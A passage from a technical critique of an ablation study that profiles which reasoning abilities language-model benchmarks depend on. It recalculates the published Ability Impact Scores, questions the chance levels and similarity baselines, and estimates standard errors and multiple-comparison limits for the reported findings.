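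| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |

MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder than MMLU, with ten options per question instead of four. A language model wrote the extra wrong answers, and the new options seem to reveal more about the correct answer than the old ones did. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites similar findings and asks whether the random-guess baseline suits language models at all.

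These figures would be too high as chance levels for the AIS, though, because they measure how much information the options contain, not how much a given model uses. Without the extra training, the same Qwen model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model doesn't have to use these clues when it can see the question. A measured chance level should come from testing the profiled model itself with the question removed.

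The choice of chance level could change a profile considerably on HellaSwag. In Chizhov and colleagues' test, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 84% with the scene and 62% without it. If an ablation lowered its accuracy from 84% to 80%, the AIS would be 4 / 59 = 0.07 with the theoretical chance level of 25% and 4 / 22 = 0.18 with the measured level of 62%.

The larger figure has a flaw. The denominator covers only the accuracy that depends on the scene, but the numerator includes any lost ability to spot badly written endings. Fixing this requires testing the ablated model without the scene as well. If $P_0$ and $P_0'$ are the intact and ablated accuracies without the scene, the better score is

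$$\frac{(P - P_0) - (P' - P_0')}{P - P_0}.$$

If the ablation lowers accuracy without the scene from 62% to 60%, the result is (22 − 20) / 22 = 0.09. The ablation removed about 9% of the accuracy that depended on the scene, and the rest of the drop comes from the model getting worse at judging the endings by themselves. The extra test requires one more run of the benchmark per ablation.

Guessing also gives a range of scores. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) examines how this matters when researchers try several prompts and report the best one. On 100 two-choice questions, the best of ten random guessers should score about 57.5%, not 50%. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach that level. Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 prompts per task on six language models and 16 tasks. In 255 cases the best prompt beat the usual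 chance level, but in 56 of those it did no better than the expected best of an equal number of random guessers.

The largest of ten accuracy drops will be larger than the average drop even if all ten ablations do the same general damage. If we use the largest drop to pick out the most important of ten abilities, it is therefore fair to compare it with the largest drop from ten random ablations.

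### The published scores don't match the formula

Kim and colleagues report both accuracies and AIS values for two abilities on two benchmarks, GSM8K and NQ-Open, so readers can recalculate four of their scores. Both benchmarks require written answers, for which Kim and colleagues state a chance level of 0. The table uses their accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B with only MLP weights zeroed, the same model and type of ablation as in their published profiles.

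| Benchmark | Ablated ability | $P$ | $P'$ | Drop | AIS with $c = 0$ | AIS with $c = 0.25$ | Printed AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Contextual recall | 0.773 | 0.7354 | 0.0376 | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.0723 |
| GSM8K | Quantitative reasoning | 0.773 | 0.7422 | 0.0308 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.0598 |
| NQ-Open | Contextual recall | 0.1789 | 0.1202 | 0.0587 | 0.328 | −0.826 | 0.0884 |
| NQ-Open | Quantitative reasoning | 0.1789 | 0.1357 | 0.0432 | 0.241 | −0.608 | 0.0696 |

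The printed GSM8K scores are about 1.5 times what the formula gives with the stated chance level. They are close to what it would give with a chance level of 0.25, the value for four-choice questions.

That value can't explain the NQ-Open scores, since it would make them negative. Solving the formula for the chance level gives

$$c = P - \frac{P - P'}{\mathrm{AIS}},$$

which comes to −0.49 for contextual recall and −0.44 for quantitative reasoning. An accuracy can't be negative, and the two scores should imply the same chance level anyway.

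Another check doesn't require the chance level. Both abilities have the same denominator on a given benchmark, so the ratio of their scores should equal the ratio of their drops. For GSM8K the two ratios nearly agree, at 1.21 and 1.22. For NQ-Open the ratio of the printed scores is 1.27 and the ratio of the drops is 1.36, a gap too large to come from rounding. So no chance level would make the printed NQ-Open scores consistent with the printed accuracies.

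The text also conflicts with the scores for LogiQA, a four-choice test of logical reasoning. Kim and colleagues write that disabling long-term knowledge, semantic relationships or quantitative reasoning raises LogiQA accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. But the lowest of the three scores is −0.0098, which would be a gain of only 0.0098 × 0.75, or 0.74 points, even if the intact model answered every question correctly. They report a similar gain on WinoGrande, a two-choice pronoun test, where the lowest score, −0.0016, corresponds to a gain of at most 0.08 points.

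These errors matter most for comparisons between benchmarks. After the recalculation, contextual recall still scores higher than quantitative reasoning on both GSM8K and NQ-Open. But the GSM8K scores shrink by a third, to just under the team's 0.05 cutoff for drawing the main links between abilities and benchmarks, while the NQ-Open scores grow to about three and a half times their published values.

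This affects one of the paper's main findings, that the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP have the largest scores. The paper prints contextual recall scores of 0.149 for HumanEval and 0.092 for MBPP, and quantitative reasoning scores of 0.227 and 0.112. If those are right, the recalculated NQ-Open scores of 0.328 and 0.241 are higher than all four, so NQ-Open, a factual quiz, would depend more on these two abilities than either programming test does.

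Nobody can check the other 96 scores for Llama from the paper alone. In the published version, Kim and colleagues say that an appendix table gives both the raw accuracies and the scores, but it contains only the scores. The conference's online record of the paper showed no correction as of February 2026, and neither did the first author's web page as of June 2026. That page links to the paper's code, so the natural way to check the scores would be to rerun the code and publish the accuracies.

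### Comparing profiles between models

Kim and colleagues also profiled Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and they conclude that the three models have broadly similar profiles. To compare two models on one benchmark, they rescale each model's ten scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$s_a = \frac{\mathrm{AIS}_a - \min(\mathrm{AIS})}{\max(\mathrm{AIS}) - \min(\mathrm{AIS})}.$$

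This method, called min-max scaling, preserves the relative spacing of the abilities' scores but discards the size of the effects. On MBPP, Llama's scores range only from 0.092 for deduction and contextual recall to 0.132 for induction. Scaling turns these into 0 and 1, so deduction and contextual recall seem not to matter at all. A model whose scores were all ten times smaller would have the same scaled profile.

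The team then calculates the Jensen-Shannon similarity. It applies to distributions, which are lists of shares that sum to one, so each scaled profile has to be divided by its total first. If $p$ and $q$ are the two lists and $m$ is their average, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{JSS} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sum_a p_a \log_2\frac{p_a}{m_a} + \sum_a q_a \log_2\frac{q_a}{m_a}\right].$$

Identical profiles score 1, and profiles with no ability in common score 0. Across benchmarks and pairs of models, Kim and colleagues report similarities from 0.53 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.64. Every value lies above their reference line of 0.5, which they take as evidence of agreement.

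Unrelated profiles would not score 0.5, even though that line is halfway along the scale. The paper's own numbers for CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open make this clear. Its second main finding is that these benchmarks rely on markedly different mixtures of abilities. The table applies the team's procedure to Llama's printed scores for both. The last column shows how much each ability adds to the divergence, which is 1 minus the similarity.

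| Ability | CommonsenseQA: AIS | Share after scaling | NQ-Open: AIS | Share after scaling | Added divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | 0.0426 | 0.101 | 0.0480 | 0.056 | 0.005 |
| Commonsense and causal reasoning | 0.0256 | 0 | 0.0648 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| Contextual recall | 0.0381 | 0.074 | 0.0884 | 0.136 | 0.007 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.0486 | 0.136 | 0.0591 | 0.078 | 0.006 |
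| Inductive reasoning | 0.0635 | 0.225 | 0.0193 | 0 | 0.112 |
| Long-term knowledge recall | 0.0364 | 0.064 | 0.0861 | 0.131 | 0.009 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.0472 | 0.128 | 0.0696 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Semantic relationship comprehension | 0.0256 | 0 | 0.0783 | 0.116 | 0.058 |
| Spatial and geometrical reasoning | 0.0561 | 0.181 | 0.0942 | 0.147 | 0.001 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.0411 | 0.092 | 0.0936 | 0.146 | 0.005 |

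The divergence adds up to about 0.25, so the similarity is 0.75. Inductive reasoning is the most important ability for CommonsenseQA and the least important for NQ-Open, and the correlation between the two columns of scores is −0.42. The paper presents this pair as a contrast, yet its similarity is higher than the average of 0.64 that the paper uses as evidence of agreement between models.

The measure is generous because most of the shares in a ten-part profile are fairly small and similar in size. To see what pure chance would give, suppose that all ten entries in both profiles are independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each profile then has a total of about 5. If we treat the totals as exactly 5, the expected divergence is

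$$E\left[x\log_2\frac{2x}{x+y} + y\log_2\frac{2y}{x+y}\right] \approx 0.15,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are two such random numbers. This gives a similarity of about 0.85, and allowing for variation in the totals raises it to about 0.86. Min-max scaling lowers it to a little under 0.8, because every scaled profile contains a 0, and a zero opposite a large share adds a lot of divergence. The calculation uses base-2 logarithms, which match the paper's stated range of 0 to 1. With natural logarithms, unrelated profiles would score even higher.

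So the reported mean of 0.64 is below what unrelated profiles would score under these assumptions. This doesn't show that the three models disagree, because real scores may not be spread evenly. If a few abilities dominate each profile, unrelated profiles overlap less and score lower. If each profile consists of a single ability, two unrelated profiles usually score 0. The mean is therefore weak evidence for or against agreement between the models, and the fact that it is above 0.5 adds almost nothing to that evidence.

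*Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) describes a similar problem with a reference point. It places 21 combinations of model and scoring rule on a scale between two patterns of choice, labeled "salience" and "Bayes". An earlier version of the analysis stressed that the models fell outside that range. This was true but nearly meaningless, because random choices fell further outside it than 20 of the 21 combinations did.

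A shuffling test would provide a suitable baseline for judging how similar two models' profiles are. The experimenter would randomly reassign one model's ten scores for a benchmark among the abilities, recalculate the similarity with the other model's profile, and repeat this thousands of times. If the real similarity is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, similar abilities matter in both models, however uneven the profiles are. The test requires the scores for all three models, but the paper prints them only for Llama.

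## What the published profiles show, and how much of it is noise

The table shows all 100 scores that Kim and colleagues publish for Llama-3.1-8B, with each benchmark's average in the last column. Logical Deduction is a set of five-choice logic puzzles from the BIG-Bench collection, and CommonsenseQA is a five-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Benchmark | Analogical | Commonsense | Contextual recall | Deductive | Inductive | Long-term knowledge | Quantitative | Semantic relationships | Spatial | Temporal | Average |
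|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.0833 | 0.0583 | 0.0723 | 0.0750 | 0.0499 | 0.0913 | 0.0598 | 0.0872 | 0.0598 | 0.0441 | 0.068 |
| ARC | 0.0398 | 0.0083 | 0.0229 | 0.0229 | 0.0338 | 0.0083 | 0.0116 | 0.0182 | 0.0291 | 0.0165 | 0.021 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0337 | 0.0337 | 0.0345 | 0.0273 | 0.0406 | 0.0309 | 0.0239 | 0.0330 | 0.0348 | 0.0309 | 0.032 |
| LogiQA | 0.0163 | 0.0332 | 0.0210 | 0.0188 | 0.0254 | −0.0098 | −0.0031 | −0.0065 | 0.0059 | 0.0332 | 0.013 |
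| Logical Deduction | 0.0114 | 0.0439 | 0.0334 | 0.0678 | 0.0500 | 0.0466 | 0.0692 | 0.0447 | 0.0344 | 0.0457 | 0.045 |
| WinoGrande | 0.0032 | 0.0198 | 0.0168 | 0.0210 | 0.0337 | 0.0198 | 0.0153 | −0.0016 | 0.0092 | −0.0016 | 0.014 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.0426 | 0.0256 | 0.0381 | 0.0486 | 0.0635 | 0.0364 | 0.0472 | 0.0256 | 0.0561 | 0.0411 | 0.042 |
| NQ-Open | 0.0480 | 0.0648 | 0.0884 | 0.0591 | 0.0193 | 0.0861 | 0.0696 | 0.0783 | 0.0942 | 0.0936 | 0.070 |
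| HumanEval | 0.1006 | 0.2730 | 0.1494 | 0.0469 | 0.1678 | 0.2657 | 0.2272 | 0.3275 | 0.1304 | 0.2430 | 0.193 |
| MBPP | 0.1090 | 0.1220 | 0.0922 | 0.0922 | 0.1316 | 0.1090 | 0.1123 | 0.1220 | 0.1156 | 0.1220 | 0.113 |

### The four findings

*Benchmarks depend on a mix of abilities.* On GSM8K, a mathematics test, disabling long-term knowledge does the most damage, and quantitative reasoning ties for sixth. ARC is a science exam, so it is odd that it depends most on analogical reasoning and least on commonsense and long-term knowledge. Deduction ranks fifth on LogiQA, even though the test consists of logic problems.

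By the team's cutoff of 0.05, ARC, HellaSwag, LogiQA and WinoGrande don't depend on any of the ten abilities. Of the 39 scores above the cutoff, 35 belong to the four benchmarks with written answers: GSM8K, NQ-Open, HumanEval and MBPP.

*Benchmarks with similar labels can depend on different mixtures of abilities.* The team's example is two knowledge tests, CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open. Inductive reasoning has the highest score on CommonsenseQA and the lowest on NQ-Open. The team adds that Llama gets 77.1% on CommonsenseQA and 17.9% on NQ-Open, while Qwen gets 82.7% and 4.7%. But a model could score much lower on NQ-Open simply because it has to produce the exact answer with no options to choose from. The two logic tests, Logical Deduction and LogiQA, would make a fairer pair, since both are multiple choice. Quantitative reasoning has the highest score on Logical Deduction (0.0692) and a score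 just below zero on LogiQA.

*Programming tests depend on many abilities.* HumanEval and MBPP have the highest averages in the table. HumanEval also has the highest single score, 0.3275 for semantic relationships, which the team attributes to the need to interpret a function's specification precisely. The team concludes that programming tests depend on broad competence, and that training a model on one narrow skill therefore brings only modest gains. The experiments don't test the claim about training, because they only measure what a model loses when weights are zeroed.

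Five of the 100 scores are negative (three on LogiQA and two on WinoGrande), meaning that the ablation improved the model's performance. The team's explanation is that the disabled ability was irrelevant to the benchmark and had been interfering.

Kim and colleagues report no error bars or repeat runs, so readers have to work out how much of this pattern could be chance.

### The standard error of an accuracy drop

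Suppose that an ablated model gets $L$ questions wrong that the intact model got right, and $G$ questions right that the intact model got wrong, out of $N$. The accuracy drop is $(L-G)/N$. Its standard error, which is roughly how far the drop would typically move if the benchmark's makers had picked other questions of the same kind, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{L + G - \frac{(L-G)^2}{N}}.$$

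This is the paired standard error that Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for comparing two models on the same questions, rewritten for answers that are either right or wrong. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing under the square root.

HumanEval makes a good example because it is small. It has 164 problems, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced it. Kim and colleagues don't print Llama's accuracy on it, so assume that the intact model solves 98 problems, or about 60%. Suppose an ablation loses 25 of these and gains 5 others. The drop is 20/164, or 12.2 percentage points, and its standard error is

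$$\frac{1}{164}\sqrt{30 - \frac{20^2}{164}} \approx 0.032.$$

Dividing both by 0.60 gives an AIS of 0.20 with a standard error of about 0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.31 and contains eight of the ten published HumanEval scores, all but deduction (0.0469) and semantic relationships (0.3275).

Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different sets of problems would give a standard error of 5.5 points instead of 3.2. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports standard errors of 6 points unpaired and 4 points paired for a typical pair of models on HumanEval. An ablated model should be more similar to its intact version than two unrelated models are to each other, so 3.2 is plausible.

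The calculation treats the intact model's accuracy as exact, although the AIS divides by it. It also relies on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when there are few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks and found that nominal 95% intervals for a single model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

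Their remedy for ratios such as the F1 score, a common measure of classification, also works for the AIS. The experimenter first sorts the problems into four groups: solved by both models (73 in the example), lost (25), gained (5) and solved by neither (61). The experimenter then adds 1 to each count and draws thousands of random sets of four shares from the matching Dirichlet distribution, which describes how uncertain the true shares are. The interval is the range of AIS values across these draws after discarding the lowest and highest 2.5%. In this example it is roughly 0.10 to 0.30, so the simple formula was close, although analogical reasoning (0.1006) is now right at the edge.

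The example also assumes one answer per problem, but the published HumanEval scores can't have been calculated that way. With a chance level of 0, each score would be the number of problems lost divided by the number the intact model solved. Deduction's score of 0.0469 could then only be 3/64 or 6/128, and no fraction with either denominator rounds to analogical reasoning's 0.1006. A chance level of 0.25 doesn't fit the scores either. Perhaps the team averaged several answers per problem, which would make the scores more precise, since Wang puts the paired standard error on HumanEval at 1 to 2 points with enough averaging.

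### Which differences between abilities exceed the noise

Most of the team's claims are about which abilities matter more than others. Testing them requires comparing two ablated models directly, because an interval for a single score doesn't show whether two scores differ. If one model solves $g$ more questions than the other, and exactly one of them is right on $m$ questions, the difference is about $g/\sqrt{m}$ standard errors.

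GSM8K has 1,319 problems, and the printed accuracies imply that Llama solves 1,020 of them intact, 970 without contextual recall and 979 without quantitative reasoning. The loss of 50 problems without contextual recall is more than noise. Even if the ablated model had solved all 299 problems that the intact model got wrong, and failed 349 that the intact model solved, the drop would still be 1.97 standard errors. The difference of nine problems between the two ablated models is probably not significant. It would be significant only if their results differed on 21 problems or fewer, which is unlikely when each model's results differ from the intact model's on at least 41.

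We can do the same calculation for other benchmarks once we know their sizes. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) lists 1,172 test questions for the harder part of ARC, and validation sets of 1,221 questions for CommonsenseQA and 10,042 for HellaSwag. Researchers usually test models on WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions because the answers to its test questions aren't public, as *WinoWhat* (2025) notes. MBPP has about 500 test problems, numbered 11 to 511 in *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data based on Orthogonal Rules* (2024). *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) mentions 867 test questions, but *Fact-driven Logical Reasoning for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2021) puts 651 of the same 8,678 questions in the test set. We use 651 here.

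Picking out the highest and lowest of ten scores in effect compares all 45 possible pairs, and the widest of 45 gaps will often look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, a gap then has to exceed 3.26 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to count as significant.

The table applies both thresholds to the gap between the highest and lowest ability on each benchmark. The two "limit" columns show how many questions the two ablated models could disagree on before the gap is no longer significant. The last column shows how many disagreements to expect between two different models of similar accuracy, using Wang's rule of thumb that the number is about $NP(1-P)$. Kim and colleagues report the intact accuracy for GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, and the other accuracies are assumed. The GSM8K gap is based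 on a chance level of 0.25, which fits the printed scores.

| Benchmark | Questions | Intact accuracy | Gap in questions | Limit for one planned comparison | Limit after correcting for 45 pairs | Typical disagreements between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 60% (assumed) | 28 | Any number | 80 | 40 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 80% (assumed) | 92 | 2,200 | 800 | 1,600 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 77.3% | 33 | 280 | 100 | 230 |
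| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 77.1% | 26 | 180 | 60 | 220 |
| ARC | 1,172 | 80% (assumed) | 20 | 100 | 40 | 190 |
| MBPP | 500 | 60% (assumed) | 12 | 40 | 14 | 120 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 75% (assumed) | 11 | 30 | 11 | 240 |
| LogiQA | 651 | 50% (assumed) | 7 | 12 | None | 160 |

HumanEval is the only benchmark where the gap would clearly survive the correction. Llama seems to lose more programming ability when the semantic-relationship weights are disabled than when the deduction weights are. This is a little surprising for the smallest benchmark, but its scores are by far the most spread out. HellaSwag's scores are small, but it has so many questions that its gap could also be real if two ablated copies of Llama disagree only half as often as two unrelated models. The same is true of GSM8K.

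The ranking of abilities on LogiQA, WinoGrande and MBPP is probably mostly noise. For example, if the intact model scores 50% on LogiQA, the claim that the benchmark depends on temporal and commonsense reasoning is based on only five or six fewer correct answers when each ability is disabled. On MBPP, three abilities have the same score, and the highest and lowest scores are about 12 problems apart.

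This affects the four findings differently. Scores on programming tests do fall more than most when weights are zeroed. Even on MBPP, the average ablation reduces the number of problems solved by about 34 out of 500, under the assumption above. If the model lost 50 problems and gained 16, that drop would be more than four standard errors. But ten nearly equal scores on MBPP could mean either that the test needs all ten abilities or that all ten ablations do much the same general damage. The same ambiguity applies to the finding that benchmarks mix abilities. The scores support it in the weak sense that nearly every ablation lowers scores on nearly every benchmark, but the particular mixtures are mostly uncertain.

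The evidence that benchmarks with similar labels depend on different mixtures of abilities is weaker. It comes largely from inductive reasoning. With that ability disabled, the model answers about 44 fewer CommonsenseQA questions correctly, compared with 18 fewer for the two lowest abilities. That gap might be real, but the team chose this example from ten abilities and many pairs of benchmarks. The contrast between the two logic tests is no stronger as evidence, because one of them is LogiQA.

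Reading all 100 scores as separate results raises the same problem on a larger scale. If no ablation had any effect, about five of the 100 drops would pass the usual 5% test. Correcting for 100 tests raises the threshold to about 3.5 standard errors. The invented HumanEval drop of 20 problems would pass, at 3.8 standard errors. A drop of five problems, about what deduction's published score implies, would pass even the ordinary threshold only if the ablated model solved almost none of the problems that the intact model had failed.

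### Ablations that raise a score

Even the largest LogiQA gain is at most 0.74 percentage points, which is fewer than five of the 651 questions. If the intact model scores 50%, the gain is one or two questions.

A net gain of four questions can't be statistically significant at the 5% level, whatever mix of gains and losses produced it. In the most favorable case, the ablated model gained four questions and lost none. If ablation were equally likely to turn a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, four changes would all go in the same direction 12.5% of the time. Getting below 5% would take at least six changes, all in the same direction.

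The two negative WinoGrande scores, both −0.0016, are smaller still. At the stated chance level of 50%, this score would mean that a model with 75% accuracy gained half a correct answer, which is impossible on a single run. At a chance level of 25%, which also fits the GSM8K scores, the gain is exactly one correct answer.

The team calls these gains negative transfer, meaning that knowledge of one kind makes a system worse at something else. The team argues that the right answer in LogiQA follows from the premises alone, so outside facts and numerical shortcuts can only lead a model toward wrong options that sound plausible. This hypothesis is reasonable, since Liu and colleagues built LogiQA from civil service exams, removed questions that were heavy on mathematics, and say that the rest don't rely much on outside knowledge. People also make this mistake when they accept a bad argument because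 they already believe its conclusion.

But an unnecessary ability should score zero, and a negative score would mean that the ability hurts performance. Only LogiQA and WinoGrande have negative scores, which the team takes as a sign that these two benchmarks contain misleading cues. Chance is a simpler explanation. The two benchmarks have the lowest averages in the table, 0.013 and 0.014, and when scores vary by chance around an average that low, some will fall below zero.

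Kim and colleagues' explanation for WinoGrande also conflicts with their own scores. WinoGrande asks which of two people or things a blank in a sentence refers to, and its makers filtered the questions to remove superficial clues. Kim and colleagues suggest that world knowledge and habits of thought about the order of events bring those clues back. If so, disabling long-term knowledge should help, and its score should be negative. The score is positive (0.0198), as is the score for commonsense.

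Better evidence for negative transfer wouldn't be hard to collect. Profiling doesn't train the model on LogiQA, so it can use all 8,678 questions instead of only the 651 in the test set. If ablation changes whether the answer is right on one question in ten, using every question reduces the standard error of the change in accuracy from about 1.2 points to 0.34. A true gain of 1 to 2 points, the size the team reports, could then be distinguished from noise. The gain should also appear in Qwen and Mistral, and it should be larger than the gain from zeroing random weights.

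The most direct test would be to read the questions that only the ablated model gets right. The intact model's wrong answers to these questions should be true or believable in the real world but not follow from the premises. If they look no different from its other wrong answers, the gains are probably luck.

### Variation from the search, the prompt and the decoding

A paired standard error measures only the uncertainty from the choice of benchmark questions. Kim and colleagues also chose 2,000 diagnostic questions for each ability, and another 2,000 might have led them to set other weights to zero.

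Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this kind of instability in searches for circuits, using relatives of attribution patching on GPT-2 and two small Llama models. They created 100 new versions of each dataset by bootstrapping, which means drawing examples at random from the original so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They then repeated the whole search on each version. For two resulting circuits $E_1$ and $E_2$, they calculated the Jaccard index,

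$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|},$$

which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56. If two circuits are the same size, this means that about 28% of each is missing from the other. The Llama circuits varied more than those of the smaller GPT-2, which is a bad sign for models of 8 billion parameters.

Other searches have been much more stable. MathNeuro's sets of weights were about 95% the same from one sample to the next. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a search that runs on many random subsets of the data and keeps only the components it selects often enough. Over 40 repetitions on an image-recognition task, the resulting sets of components had an average Jaccard index of 0.97. All 40 repetitions used the same underlying images, which inflates that figure, but profiling could sensibly leave out borderline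 components in the same way.

Kim and colleagues' search could resemble either case. It selects about 58 million weights, whereas many of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found had fewer than 30 connections, so replacing some of the weights may hardly change the scores. Their importance score also includes the size of the weight, which is the same for every sample. The only way to find out is to repeat the search and compare the final scores. If the HumanEval score for one ability varied between searches with a standard deviation of 0.03, for instance, its total standard error would rise from 0.05 to

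$$\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 0.058.$$

The wording of the prompt and the rule for extracting the answer from the model's text can also change scores. This matters more than usual after an ablation, because a damaged model may still answer correctly in one format but not in another. Running the benchmark in two or three formats would distinguish the loss of an ability from difficulty with a particular format.

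Kim and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token. This makes a run repeatable but doesn't remove the underlying noise. When two tokens are almost equally likely, zeroing a few irrelevant weights can change which one the model chooses, and in a long solution everything after that token may change too.

Miller gives an example in which greedy decoding adds noise. Suppose the probability that a model answers a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Greedy decoding rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. For multiple-choice tests that don't need written reasoning, Miller recommends scoring the probability of the correct option instead. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 then counts as a loss of 0.3, whereas greedy decoding would record no change.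 For written answers, one can sample several per question and average their scores. In a similar example, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the benchmark score.

Finally, the questions may not be independent. *WinoGrande* (2019) reports that its questions were written in pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers, and that about two-thirds still have their twin. If an ablation tends to make the model start getting both twins wrong together, the formula above gives too small a standard error. If it makes the model ignore the word that distinguishes them, the model may start getting one twin wrong and the other right, and the formula gives too large a standard error. Miller's remedy is to treat each pair as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering tripled the standard error.

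These sources of error add up. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. The true standard errors would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

### What a sound profile would contain

A sound profile would give the counts behind each score and an interval. With invented counts, an entry for semantic relationships on HumanEval might report that the intact model solved 98 of 164 problems and the ablated model solved 66, with 37 lost and 5 gained, for an AIS of 0.33 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.45). A reader could then check the chance level and the arithmetic, and see that the score isn't close to zero.

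A claim that one ability matters more than another needs its own confidence interval, calculated from the two ablated models' answers to the same questions. Experimenters should either name these comparisons in advance or correct for the number they looked at. *evalci* (2026) presents a free software library for such question-by-question comparisons.

Each ability also needs several searches on resampled diagnostic questions. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8. At 25 minutes per search, 100 searches for each of ten abilities would take about 17 days on Kim and colleagues' eight-chip machine, not counting the benchmarks. Ten searches per ability would take less than two days and would show whether the scores are stable. It would also help to run the same procedure with nothing disabled, once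 with the usual prompt and once with a reworded one, because any ability that then appears to be lost is a measure of the noise.

The easiest improvement is to publish the result for each question. For the eight benchmarks in the table above, that would be a list of about 16,000 questions, each marked right or wrong for the intact model and for each of the ten ablated ones. Kim and colleagues must have produced these marks to calculate their accuracies, and anyone could use them to replace the figures assumed here with measured ones.

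## Whether the damage is specific to the ability

Zeroing any 1% of a model's MLP weights might make it slightly worse at everything. Scores would then fall on every benchmark, but most on fragile ones, whose scores are most sensitive to small errors. Someone who zeroed ten sets of weights and named them after ten abilities would conclude that the fragile benchmarks need many abilities. Kim and colleagues draw this conclusion about programming tests.

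A simple formula for this rival explanation is

$$\text{drop}_{b,a} \approx f_b \, s_a,$$

where $f_b$ is the fragility of benchmark $b$ and $s_a$ is the severity of ablation $a$, meaning how much general damage it does. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the benchmark needs the ability.

Two experiments would test this explanation directly. One would zero randomly chosen weights and run the same benchmarks. The other would give each ablated model all ten sets of diagnostic questions, since a model without its deduction weights should do worse on deduction than on questions about time. Kim and colleagues report neither experiment, so the evidence has to come from patterns in their published scores and from other studies.

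### Splitting the variation in the published scores

The 100 published scores for Llama-3.1-8B average 0.061. We can measure how much they vary by squaring each score's distance from that average and adding up the squares. If we replace every score with its benchmark's average and repeat the sum, we get the part of the variation that lies between benchmarks. Doing the same with each ability's average gives the part between abilities. The rest comes from particular pairings of a benchmark with an ability, such as HumanEval with semantic relationships.

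| Source of variation | All ten benchmarks | Without HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between benchmarks | 76% | 83% |
| Differences between abilities | 2% | 0.3% |
| Particular pairings | 22% | 17% |

So we can predict most of a score from the benchmark alone, and knowing the ability as well adds almost nothing. The ability averages account for only 7% of the variation within benchmarks, less than the roughly 10% they would account for if we shuffled the ten scores within each benchmark at random.

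Most of the evidence that different ablations have different effects comes from HumanEval, which accounts for 80% of the variation within benchmarks. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and based on the standard error estimated earlier, sampling noise could produce up to about a third of HumanEval's variation.

General damage would produce a split like this, but the split doesn't prove general damage, because most of the variation would also lie between benchmarks if programming really needed all ten abilities and WinoGrande needed hardly any. Errors in the printed scores also affect the split. If all ten NQ-Open scores are too low by the same factor as the two that readers can check, NQ-Open contributes nearly as much within-benchmark variation as HumanEval does, but the share between benchmarks would still be about 80%.

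The formula also makes the stronger prediction that the abilities should come in the same order on every benchmark, because the most severe ablation does the most damage everywhere. The published scores don't fit this well. Across the ten abilities, scores on the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP have a correlation of 0.56, while scores on HumanEval and CommonsenseQA have a correlation of −0.63. This could mean that both programming tests depend on abilities that the commonsense test doesn't. But with only ten abilities, even unrelated scores reach a correlation of about 0.63 in either direction one time in twenty, and there are 45 pairs of benchmarks to choose from.

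### Why long answers are fragile

The four benchmarks that require written answers have the four highest average scores. One likely reason is that a long answer gives a model many chances to make a mistake. If each step is right with probability $q$, and any mistake makes the answer wrong, a model gets an $n$-step answer right with probability $q^n$. The table shows the effect of an ablation that lowers $q$ from 0.999 to 0.998.

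| Steps in the answer | Intact accuracy | Ablated accuracy | Ability Impact Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.001 |
| 20 | 98.0% | 96.1% | 0.020 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 81.9% | 0.095 |
| 200 | 81.9% | 67.0% | 0.181 |

The damage to each step is the same in every row, but the score rises almost in proportion to the length of the answer. Real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, and some steps are harder than others, so the actual effect may be smaller. The ablated model's answer to the problem about walking at work went wrong after a single bad step.

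Length can't be the whole explanation, because NQ-Open answers are usually short, though they do have to match the expected wording exactly.

Random ablations provide more direct evidence. Ji and colleagues disabled small random sets of neurons as a control for their work on keystone neurons. The table shows the drop in accuracy for five models in percentage points; negative numbers are gains.

| Model | Random neurons disabled | MMLU | MATH-500 | MGSM | EvalPlus |
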